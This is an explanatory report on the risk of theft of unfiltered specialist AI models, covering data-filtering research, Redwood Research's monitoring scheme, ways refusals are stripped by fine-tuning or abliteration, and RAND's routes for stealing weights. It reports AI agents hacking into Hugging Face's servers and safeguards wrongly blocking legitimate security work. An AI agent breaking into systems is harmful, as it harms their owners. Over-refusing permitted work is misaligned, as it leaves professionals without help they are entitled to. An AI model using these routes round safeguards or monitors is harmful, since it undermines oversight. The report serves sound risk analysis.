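# Theft and leakage of unfiltered specialist AI models

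## What is an unfiltered specialist model, and why would anyone steal it?

An unfiltered specialist model is an AI model that a developer trains on hazardous technical material, such as detailed virology, and reserves for vetted professionals. It is proposed as a companion to a filtered public model, which the developer would train without that material and offer to everyone. Researchers call this removal pretraining data filtering, and it is meant to keep the public model from ever learning the material. Biosecurity and security professionals, who have legitimate uses for the unfiltered model, would get access after the developer checked their identity and intended use.

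If someone with bad intentions steals the unfiltered model, the precautions taken with the public one may do little to prevent harm. No published study measures how likely such a theft is. Most of the evidence concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), so applying it to a specialist model requires some inference.

### Holding the weights and holding an account

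A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that together make up the trained model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every interaction with it.

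A user with an account sends requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answers. Because everything passes through those servers, the developer can log it, screen it or close the account. A person who holds the weights runs the model on their own hardware, and the developer sees nothing. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists monitoring, rate limits, audits and revocation among the controls available for a hosted model, and notes that many of them disappear once the weights are out.

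Someone who has the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small extra dataset, can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. A process known as "abliteration" also aims to remove them. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for download) has an abliterated version, and a search for "abliterated" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models. A thief with stolen weights and enough hardware to run them would be in the same technical position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

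### Refusing and never having learned

A developer can keep a model from giving hazardous help in two ways. The usual way is to train the model on nearly everything, then train it to refuse certain requests. Developers often add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor the traffic and block what looks dangerous. The model's weights still contain the hazardous knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that, without the safeguards OpenAI applies on its servers, this recent OpenAI model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

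Filtering removes dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which describes the research group's filtering experiments, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be helpful to someone building one, even if it never refuses a question about bombs. However, a filtered model can still use a document that someone pastes into the prompt, and a person with the right papers and enough computing power can train the material back in.

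The distinction matters for theft because refusals offer little protection once a model is stolen. The classifiers run outside the model, so a thief can leave them behind, and fine-tuning can counter the refusals trained into the weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it. Stealing an unfiltered model gives the thief capabilities that even a stolen copy of the filtered public model would lack.

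### Where the two-model proposal comes from

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris set out an early version in Redwood Research's 2024 *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They considered a small team that wants to build a biological weapon but has no top experts and gets stuck. A language model could supply many hours of the advice that human experts would refuse to give. Greenblatt and Shlegeris assumed this would take at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands, and based their plan on that number.

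The developer first removes biology data, particularly synthetic biology and virology, from the training corpus and checks that the resulting model is weak in biology. If some users need answers to biology questions, the developer fine-tunes the same base model on the removed data and serves the result through a separate endpoint (an interface for sending queries). Users of that endpoint would have to identify themselves, for instance with a passport, and might pay five times the normal price. Several AI monitors would score their queries, human experts would read the most suspicious ones, and the developer would ban offenders and report them to the FBI.

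The monitors do not need to be very good. In an illustration from Redwood Research, an attack takes 100 queries, human reviewers read only the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries, and the system has just a 5% chance of catching each query in the attack. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. This works only if the queries pass through the developer's servers.

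The same post rules out a separate endpoint for cybercrime, on the grounds that the main model will probably have to be capable of cybercrime anyway. So the proposal has always fitted biology better than computer security, although people tend to mention the two together.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) addresses a different problem. The same question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone assembling a weapon one innocent-looking step at a time. Because the wording can't distinguish the two, Wybitul wants the system to check verified credentials, such as a user's affiliation with a research institution. His design uses a single model containing a small expert module that would learn advanced virology during training. A gate would switch the module on when a question requires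 it, and an external mechanism would detect this and stop the answer if the user lacked the right credentials. Wybitul calls the module a theoretical approach that still needs testing in larger language models.

The January 2026 paper by Rathi and Radford cites both works. It is mainly about a method for filtering individual tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of whole documents, which they tested with ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. The two-model idea appears only in a few lines near the end. They write that one could imagine closed models having a filtered version for the general public and a fully capable one "accessible via trusted release". The developer would not have to train the second model from scratch, because it could add the dual-use content back reasonably efficiently, though doing so would be "still quite expensive for an adversary".

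All three works involve vetting users, but they differ on what vetted users get access to. Only Redwood Research describes a working arrangement with a separate specialist model, and that model starts out as a filtered one. "Unfiltered" therefore describes what has gone into the model by the end of training, and need not mean a second pretraining run. EleutherAI suggests giving trusted users a filtered model and access to restricted databases, which keeps the hazardous material out of the weights.

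### What professionals want it for

A security team investigating a break-in has to take apart the code the intruder left behind and work out what it did, which a safety classifier can misclassify as an attack. This happened to Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers in 2026. According to CBS News, guardrails on Anthropic's closed models mistook Hugging Face's reverse engineering for an attempted exploit and blocked it, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

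A biosecurity team may want to know whether a new mutation is likely to make a circulating virus spread more easily. The answer would help with vaccines and surveillance, but it would also help someone trying to make a virus worse. Many chatbots refuse such questions. James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, calls this "frustrating" in Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, but says he thinks it is the right thing to do. Developers are trying to attract users with these needs. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises earlier detection of threats and faster countermeasures. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists biodefence screening and vulnerability discovery among the strengths of one restricted model on its product page *Claude Mythos 5*.

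The professionals' complaints are about refusals, which a developer can reduce without changing what the model was trained on. The complaints therefore don't show that these professionals need an unfiltered model in the strict sense. A separate model is necessary only if the public one lacks the knowledge they need.

### Three kinds of restricted model

News reports and company announcements use similar language for products that differ a good deal in what a thief would gain:

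- A model pretrained without filtering has the hazardous material in its weights because the developer left it in the training data. It adds something new only where the public model was filtered.
- A model with looser refusals is the public model with some of its safeguards switched off for approved users. The training data is the same for both groups.
- A biological sequence model learns from genomes or proteins instead of prose, and it produces sequences instead of advice. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, with which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed 16 working viruses that infect and kill bacteria.

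Anthropic's access programmes offer models that refuse fewer requests. Its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, as "the same underlying model" as the public Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. When a classifier flags a public user's request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes two configurations of one model. Anthropic has narrowed the difference between the public and restricted models in at least one area. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the public model's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. By the time of *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic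 was taking applications through two schemes, one for life scientists and one for security teams.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the security scheme by running Claude Opus 5.5 through ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. With the public safeguards in place, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with the settings for defensive work, and 34 succeeded with the settings for approved penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Nothing in the report suggests that the weights changed between runs. If they didn't, the safeguards alone explain the difference, and a thief who took the weights behind the public service would have the same hacking capabilities as the penetration testers, and probably more.

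OpenAI's biology programme is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of the general model GPT-5.5 that was trained further on life-science data and trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries. It still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The extra training changed the weights, so the model differs from GPT-5.5 in more than its refusals. But OpenAI did not specifically train it on virology, and it scored 51.2% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, slightly below the 53.7% of the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists a newer version, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for a limited set of approved organisations. They have hosted-only access, which means they use the model through OpenAI's own products and interface and never receive the weights.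 According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners.

No developer has confirmed running a separate line of unfiltered models alongside a filtered public model, though one could exist. Some companies report that they filter training data for safety, but EleutherAI found in 2025 that none of them described their methods or how much they removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much hazardous material is missing from any public model.

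### The case against building one

Before a developer builds the pair, an intruder who copied all of its models would not get the hazardous material. Afterwards, one set of weights contains all of that material along with the general abilities of a frontier model. A thief who takes those weights doesn't have to collect the missing material or pay for the training needed to add it back to the public model. By offering an access programme for virologists, the developer also effectively announces that a model with the virology left in exists, so thieves know what to look for.

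The would-be bioterrorists in the 2024 proposal would want such a model. Anthropic also mentions criminals who could profit from cyberattacks and well-resourced actors seeking help with highly risky biological research. Using an account would expose these people to identity checks and monitoring. In Redwood Research's arithmetic, the 99.4% comes from a hundred separate chances to catch the user, but the developer has no such chances with a stolen copy. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say their measures do not help at all with open-source models, and a stolen model is effectively open-source for whoever has it.

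A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past a hosted model's safeguards, yields a few answers at a time, leaves traces in the developer's logs and works only until the developer fixes the flaw. Stolen weights keep working for as long as anyone has a copy, and one thief can pass them to any number of others. If that is right, filtering protects the public only until the first successful theft, and the developer can't restore that protection afterward.

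## How much of filtering's protection does one stolen copy undo?

A theft can't undo more protection than filtering provided, so a stolen copy is worth more to a thief the better filtering works. If anyone with a few hundred dollars could restore the missing material to a filtered model, stealing the unfiltered one would save the thief some money and trouble but offer little else. The thief would gain something unavailable anywhere else if nobody outside the developer could restore that material. Experiments on small models give some idea of how well filtering works.

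### What filtering keeps out of a model

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched every document for terms common in hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase passed this check and went straight into the training set.

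The stricter of two filters removed every document that failed the check, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. In the milder version, a small language model reread the flagged documents from the final phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

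The researchers then tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably damage their general knowledge.

Next, the researchers tested what someone with the weights could do. They fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training for far longer than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for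 acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

The researchers are more cautious in the paper, conceding that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

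The researchers also found a way around the filter that needs no training. They produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, made them fail again, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers add that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much.

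One experiment at Anthropic suggests that filtering can leave much of a model's harmful capability in place. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing. If that means the model lost a third of its margin over guessing, it kept the other two-thirds, and a thief who took the unfiltered version would gain only the lost third.

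### What it costs to put the material back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50. That pays for one fine-tuning run of close to 10 hours on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, at $5 an hour. The estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Compared with the $200,000 for WMDP, it suggests that a thief who steals the unfiltered model mainly saves the work of collecting and checking the material.

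Even that saving nearly disappears with models that read protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with up to 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins and, under the strictest filter, their close relatives. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but left them about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences closed the gap. The most expensive repair, on the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Most of the sequences an attacker would need are already public.

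An earlier project, BioRiskEval, got a similar result with Evo 2, one of the two genome models that researchers used to design working bacterial viruses. Evo 2's developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, out of its training data. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the BioRiskEval team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on a small set of viruses related to the ones it wanted to recover. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, the model predicted the target genomes about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training.

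The team also tried linear probing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a simple formula to read a prediction from its internal activity. With this method, the filtered Evo 2 predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as ESM2-650M, a protein model trained on unfiltered data, so filtering had apparently left some of this ability in the model.

The recovered abilities were weak, though. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of around 0.2 for Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse. Their virulence data came only from influenza A, and Evo 2 was the only filtered model they tested. In the full paper, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), they stress that they do not consider filtering completely ineffective.

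Research on language models in 2026 has been more encouraging about how much filtering removes than about how long the effect lasts. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. When they trained their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, on text without the medical tokens, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They tried to restore the missing capabilities by fine-tuning on only about half a million tokens, and they expect that substantially more would bring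 partial recovery.

A handicap of that size can still be repaired with little training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) closely followed Rathi and Radford's medical set-up and counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. At 1 billion parameters, a model filtered by document needed 100,000 tokens, and a model filtered by token needed 230,000. Glarou and Jaggi also tried training the model, at regular intervals during pretraining, to get worse at some of the medical documents the filter had removed. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the figure for document filtering.

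The 100,000 tokens are far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different tests. Predicting the next word of a medical paper probably depends in part on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly. Answering questions about hazardous biology requires particular facts and is closer to what a would-be attacker needs, though neither test measures the ability to build a weapon.

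| Study | Model | Material removed | Fine-tuning and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Hazardous biology | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens; later cost estimate under $100, excluding data |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Medical text | Recovered after 100,000 tokens, or 2.09 million with extra suppression |
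| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models, up to 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | Recovered for under $80 of computing |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Recovered after 50 steps, under an hour on one chip |

All these attacks start from the filtered model's weights. If a developer runs its filtered public model only on its own servers, outsiders can't retrain it freely and would have to start from someone else's open-weight model. The experiments also tested models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and recent open-weight models are far larger. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 501.3 billion, more than 70 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues found that repairs became more expensive as their protein models grew, and they think the cost could become a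 substantial obstacle for much larger ones.

Stealing an unfiltered protein or genome model would save an attacker little, because the data removed by filtering is mostly public and training a filtered model on it costs little. An unfiltered frontier language model could be worth much more, particularly if its developer trained it on expert material that is hard to find elsewhere. This judgement about frontier language models is an inference from small models.

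### Keeping the copy, sharing it or publishing it

Once a thief has the weights, the damage to filtering depends on who else gets them.

If the thief keeps the copy secret, only the thief gets a model without the filtering, and everyone else still has to use the filtered public model or pass the developer's vetting. An intelligence service might well prefer secrecy, since publishing the weights would reveal the break-in and give its enemies the model. A group capable of robbing a well-defended developer may also have its own biologists, and so need the model less than an amateur would. Redwood Research had in mind a small team with no top experts, and filtering would still work against other such teams. However, the developer might never discover the theft, and so might keep assuming that nobody outside its vetting scheme had the model.

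A thief could also pass copies to allies, contractors or buyers. Filtering still works against everyone without a copy, but a public leak becomes more likely as the number of holders grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance per year of leaking the weights to the public. With ten independent holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% within a year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 79% within three years. Even the original thief may guard the weights less carefully than the developer did, and a second thief could then steal them.

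Some thieves might keep the weights to themselves and sell the model's answers. Their customers would avoid the filter and the vetting while the service ran, though the police could in principle shut it down by seizing the servers.

If someone publishes the weights, filtering no longer protects against anyone who can run them. The public model still lacks the hazardous material, but people who want that material can download the unfiltered one. Weights for Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral have already leaked and spread online. Downloaders can also modify the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can pass the altered version to many others. Those people can then use it without the skill to modify the model, let alone steal it.

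### From the NSA to WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the file-sharing software of Microsoft Windows to run code on other people's machines. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA tools and tried to auction them. It published EternalBlue in April 2017. The following month WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments and operations. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

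The tools were therefore outside the NSA's control for at least eight months before EternalBlue became public. About a month after its publication, attackers used it to cause damage around the world. They did not need to be able to break into the NSA or find the flaw themselves. A stolen model could spread in the same way, and a developer that learned of a theft could not count on the first thief to keep the model private.

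The comparison is inexact in several ways, some of them worrying. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and WannaCry spread through machines whose owners had not installed the fix. No update can remove virology knowledge from a stolen copy of a model. Society can prepare with vaccines or better screening of DNA orders, but these take longer than a software update.

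On the other hand, EternalBlue was a small program that did its damage automatically, while a language model gives advice. A person who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. The comparison is closer for a model with strong hacking skills, which could attack computers directly.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

Beam gives a rough idea of the hardware needed. It uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token, but all of them normally have to be in memory. The weights take up about 501 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 251 gigabytes at half a byte, a format that Reflection AI supports. Either version is too large for one 80-gigabyte H100 but fits on a server with eight. Renting eight H100s would cost $32 an hour, at the $4 each that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

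A small group could afford that price. Closed frontier models may be larger, though their size is usually secret, and a thief also needs software that can run the stolen model. Developers of open-weight models generally help users with that software. Someone who steals only the weights of a closed model may have to reconstruct part of it, which could take considerable expertise if the model's design is unusual.

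Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a concern when the actors are well resourced, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and skill. That barrier is unlikely to last once a model is published. Volunteers could compress it further or write simpler software for running it, and others could train a smaller model on its answers (distillation). A smaller copy would probably lose some ability, but more people could use it.

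### No recall, but a limited lead

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Theft is just as irreversible, because nobody can recall or correct a stolen copy. Courts and websites could remove some public copies, which might deter casual downloaders, but nobody could confirm that every private copy was gone.

A stolen copy lasts, but its advantage over other models shrinks. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners cited estimates that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. If an open-weight model will soon offer the same abilities to anyone, a theft brings the danger forward by a few months. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of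 Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives particular weight to the harm a release would add beyond what is already possible with existing technology, and compares gpt-oss with open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

The four-month figure may be too short for an unfiltered specialist model, however, because it describes general ability. An open-weight model could catch up in mathematics and programming without learning the virology that its developer filtered out. If every leading open-weight developer filtered well, a stolen specialist model could keep its lead in virology for much longer, but that lead would end once one of them released a comparable unfiltered model. Filtering the original developer's public model would then no longer protect against people able to use the unfiltered one, even if nothing had been stolen.

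### How much a model helps in the laboratory

The remaining uncertainty is how much harm the hazardous knowledge adds once somebody has it. The most direct evidence is a randomized trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

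Novices with a language model had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without a model. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that the models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with anything from no benefit to more than a doubling.

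If the true effect is near the bottom of that range, a thief who gave an unfiltered model to novices would add little to what they could do with a search engine. Filtering would also have protected the public from very little. The effect could be larger today, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and models have improved since. In a more recent comparison, Reflection AI found that Beam gave novices no material benefit over Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. But that was a small trial of planning, with no laboratory work, and it measured Beam's benefit over another capable model.

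Neither trial tested trained microbiologists with an unfiltered specialist model. Microbiologists could do the laboratory work that most of the novices failed at, so they might get more out of the model's advice, but they would also need less of it.

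## Who could steal the weights, and by what routes?

The risk of theft depends on who could steal the model and who would want it. Stealing a well-guarded model takes skill, money or a helper inside the company, and the groups that have these are often not the ones that would gain most from advice on virology. There is better evidence about who could steal a model than about who would want to, though it concerns frontier models in general.

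### Five classes of attacker and 38 routes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy institute RAND, divides attacks into five classes of operational capacity, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The classes describe operations, so one organisation can run operations in several classes. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5.

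The researchers then list 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login details, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for example through a less secure copy of the same files. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the software that developers use to build models. The other four are access to networks through eavesdropping and similar means, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people.

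RAND asked 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies how feasible each vector would be for each class. Scores run from 1, meaning a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, to 5, meaning more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points. The experts revised the scores over several rounds, but most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. The last column below counts the vectors that scored 4 or 5, meaning at least a 60% chance of success.

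| Class | Rough scale of the operation | Who might run it | Vectors scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 0 of 38 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 2 of 38 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | 13 of 38 |
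| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies | 18 of 38 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 29 of 38 |

These chances apply to an average technology company with only basic security, so they should be lower for a developer that has invested in protection. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several steps remain. Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, so a typical terrorist group would probably succeed less often than the OC3 figures suggest.

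RAND counts eight vectors that are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though its published scores give nine. Eight of these become feasible at OC4:

- placing a candidate in a job at the company
- using leverage over the organisation as a whole
- getting past physical access controls
- an armed break-in
- penetrating protected hardware
- side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions
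- deliberate backdoors in access control products
- model extraction, which reconstructs weights from a model's answers

The ninth is a military takeover, which scores above 1 only at OC5, and even there the chance is no better than 40%.

RAND suspects that its analysis underestimates the threat from states. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. In its scores, RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and works in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use force or legal power against it.

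### An attack from outside

A real break-in would combine several vectors. For example, a criminal group in OC3 might trick an employee into giving up a login, which RAND scores at 5. If that employee has no access to the model, the group would use the account to gain wider permissions, also a 5. It would then look for a less secure copy of the weights, perhaps one left outside the main store for testing. Finding such a copy scores 3 for this class.

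The midpoints of the ranges give chances of 90%, 90% and 50%. If the steps are independent, the group has about a 40% chance of getting through all three. An intelligence agency running an OC4 operation scores 5 at every step, which gives it about a 73% chance. These figures illustrate how the scores combine and are not a forecast for any real developer. They also show how much depends on stray copies, because the third step accounts for the whole difference between the two attackers.

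The thief would still have to move the file out. RAND regards a very large file size as an advantage for the defender, because it makes copying easier to notice or block. The security that developers need depends partly on how well they use this advantage.

### Bribes, threats, planted staff and true believers

An insider can skip most of these steps. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates in OC3 because protecting against either takes a similar investment, although an employee acting alone has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate. The experts generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk.

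Bribery and extortion both score 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. By these estimates, the best criminal groups are about as likely to bribe or extort an employee as an intelligence agency is in a standard operation. A group with no hackers of its own might still be able to steal a biological model by paying an employee or threatening their family. The same budget achieves less if the developer gives only a few people access to the weights and requires two of them to approve any copying.

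Placing a candidate takes more patience, because the attacker must find someone qualified, get them hired and wait for them to gain access. RAND scores this at 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Attackers use this method against ordinary companies. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean operative who applied for a remote job with a stolen identity. KnowBe4 caught him almost at once, when he began loading malicious software onto his company laptop. Someone placed to steal a frontier model might do honest work for years first. In a specialist biology programme, the best-qualified candidates may well come from a small international field that a developer finds hard to vet.

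Some insiders would act out of conviction. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos during the Second World War, passed information about the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union and later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. An employee of an AI company could have a similar fear about a model that only one company or country controls, or could decide that virologists in poorer countries deserve the same tools as American ones. Pay rises and background checks for debt would do little to stop such a person.

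An employee who leaks the weights because they think everyone should have them may also cause more damage than one who takes a bribe. The first would publish the weights, while a buyer has reasons to keep them private. This is an inference, as no AI company has reported such a case involving a specialist model.

### The Linwei Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, is a well-documented AI insider case. According to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, which reproduces a Justice Department announcement, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and May 2023. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company.

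Ding travelled to China later that year and began joining investor meetings. In 2023 he set up a second company, Zhisuan, which proposed building systems to train large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he did not tell Google about either company, and that prosecutors accused him of having an intern use his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google.

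The stolen material described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers. It covered Google's own AI chips, its systems based on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together. The prosecutors' list does not include model weights, so Ding's files might have helped a company build a supercomputer to train models but would not have given it a trained model.

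In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had thrown out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the period in question.

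The seven trade-secret convictions stood, each carrying a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding must also pay Google's losses of about $189,000 and a fine. Business Today reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500.

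Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Ding kept uploading Google's documents for about a year. A patient insider with professional help could presumably do better. However, a company that misses the gradual copying of documents may still notice hundreds of gigabytes of weights leaving at once.

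### Has a state stolen frontier weights?

RAND's 2024 report mentions one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These leaks, from Meta and Mistral, both came through people outside the company who had received a copy, and neither was a state operation. The Ding case involved a foreign company but no weights, and the court rejected the claim that he had knowingly worked for a government. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state.

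That is only modestly reassuring, because neither the thief nor the developer would necessarily announce such a theft. RAND notes that most sophisticated state-level intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, which is longer than the most capable models have existed. Public cases probably overrepresent careless thieves.

### Who would want this particular model?

A major power with its own weapons scientists needs an AI virology adviser less than a terrorist group does. But if the major power makes the theft a top priority, it has at least a 60% chance of success with 29 of the 38 vectors, while even the best-equipped terrorist group probably has far fewer good options. If this mismatch were complete, no one able to steal the model would have much use for it.

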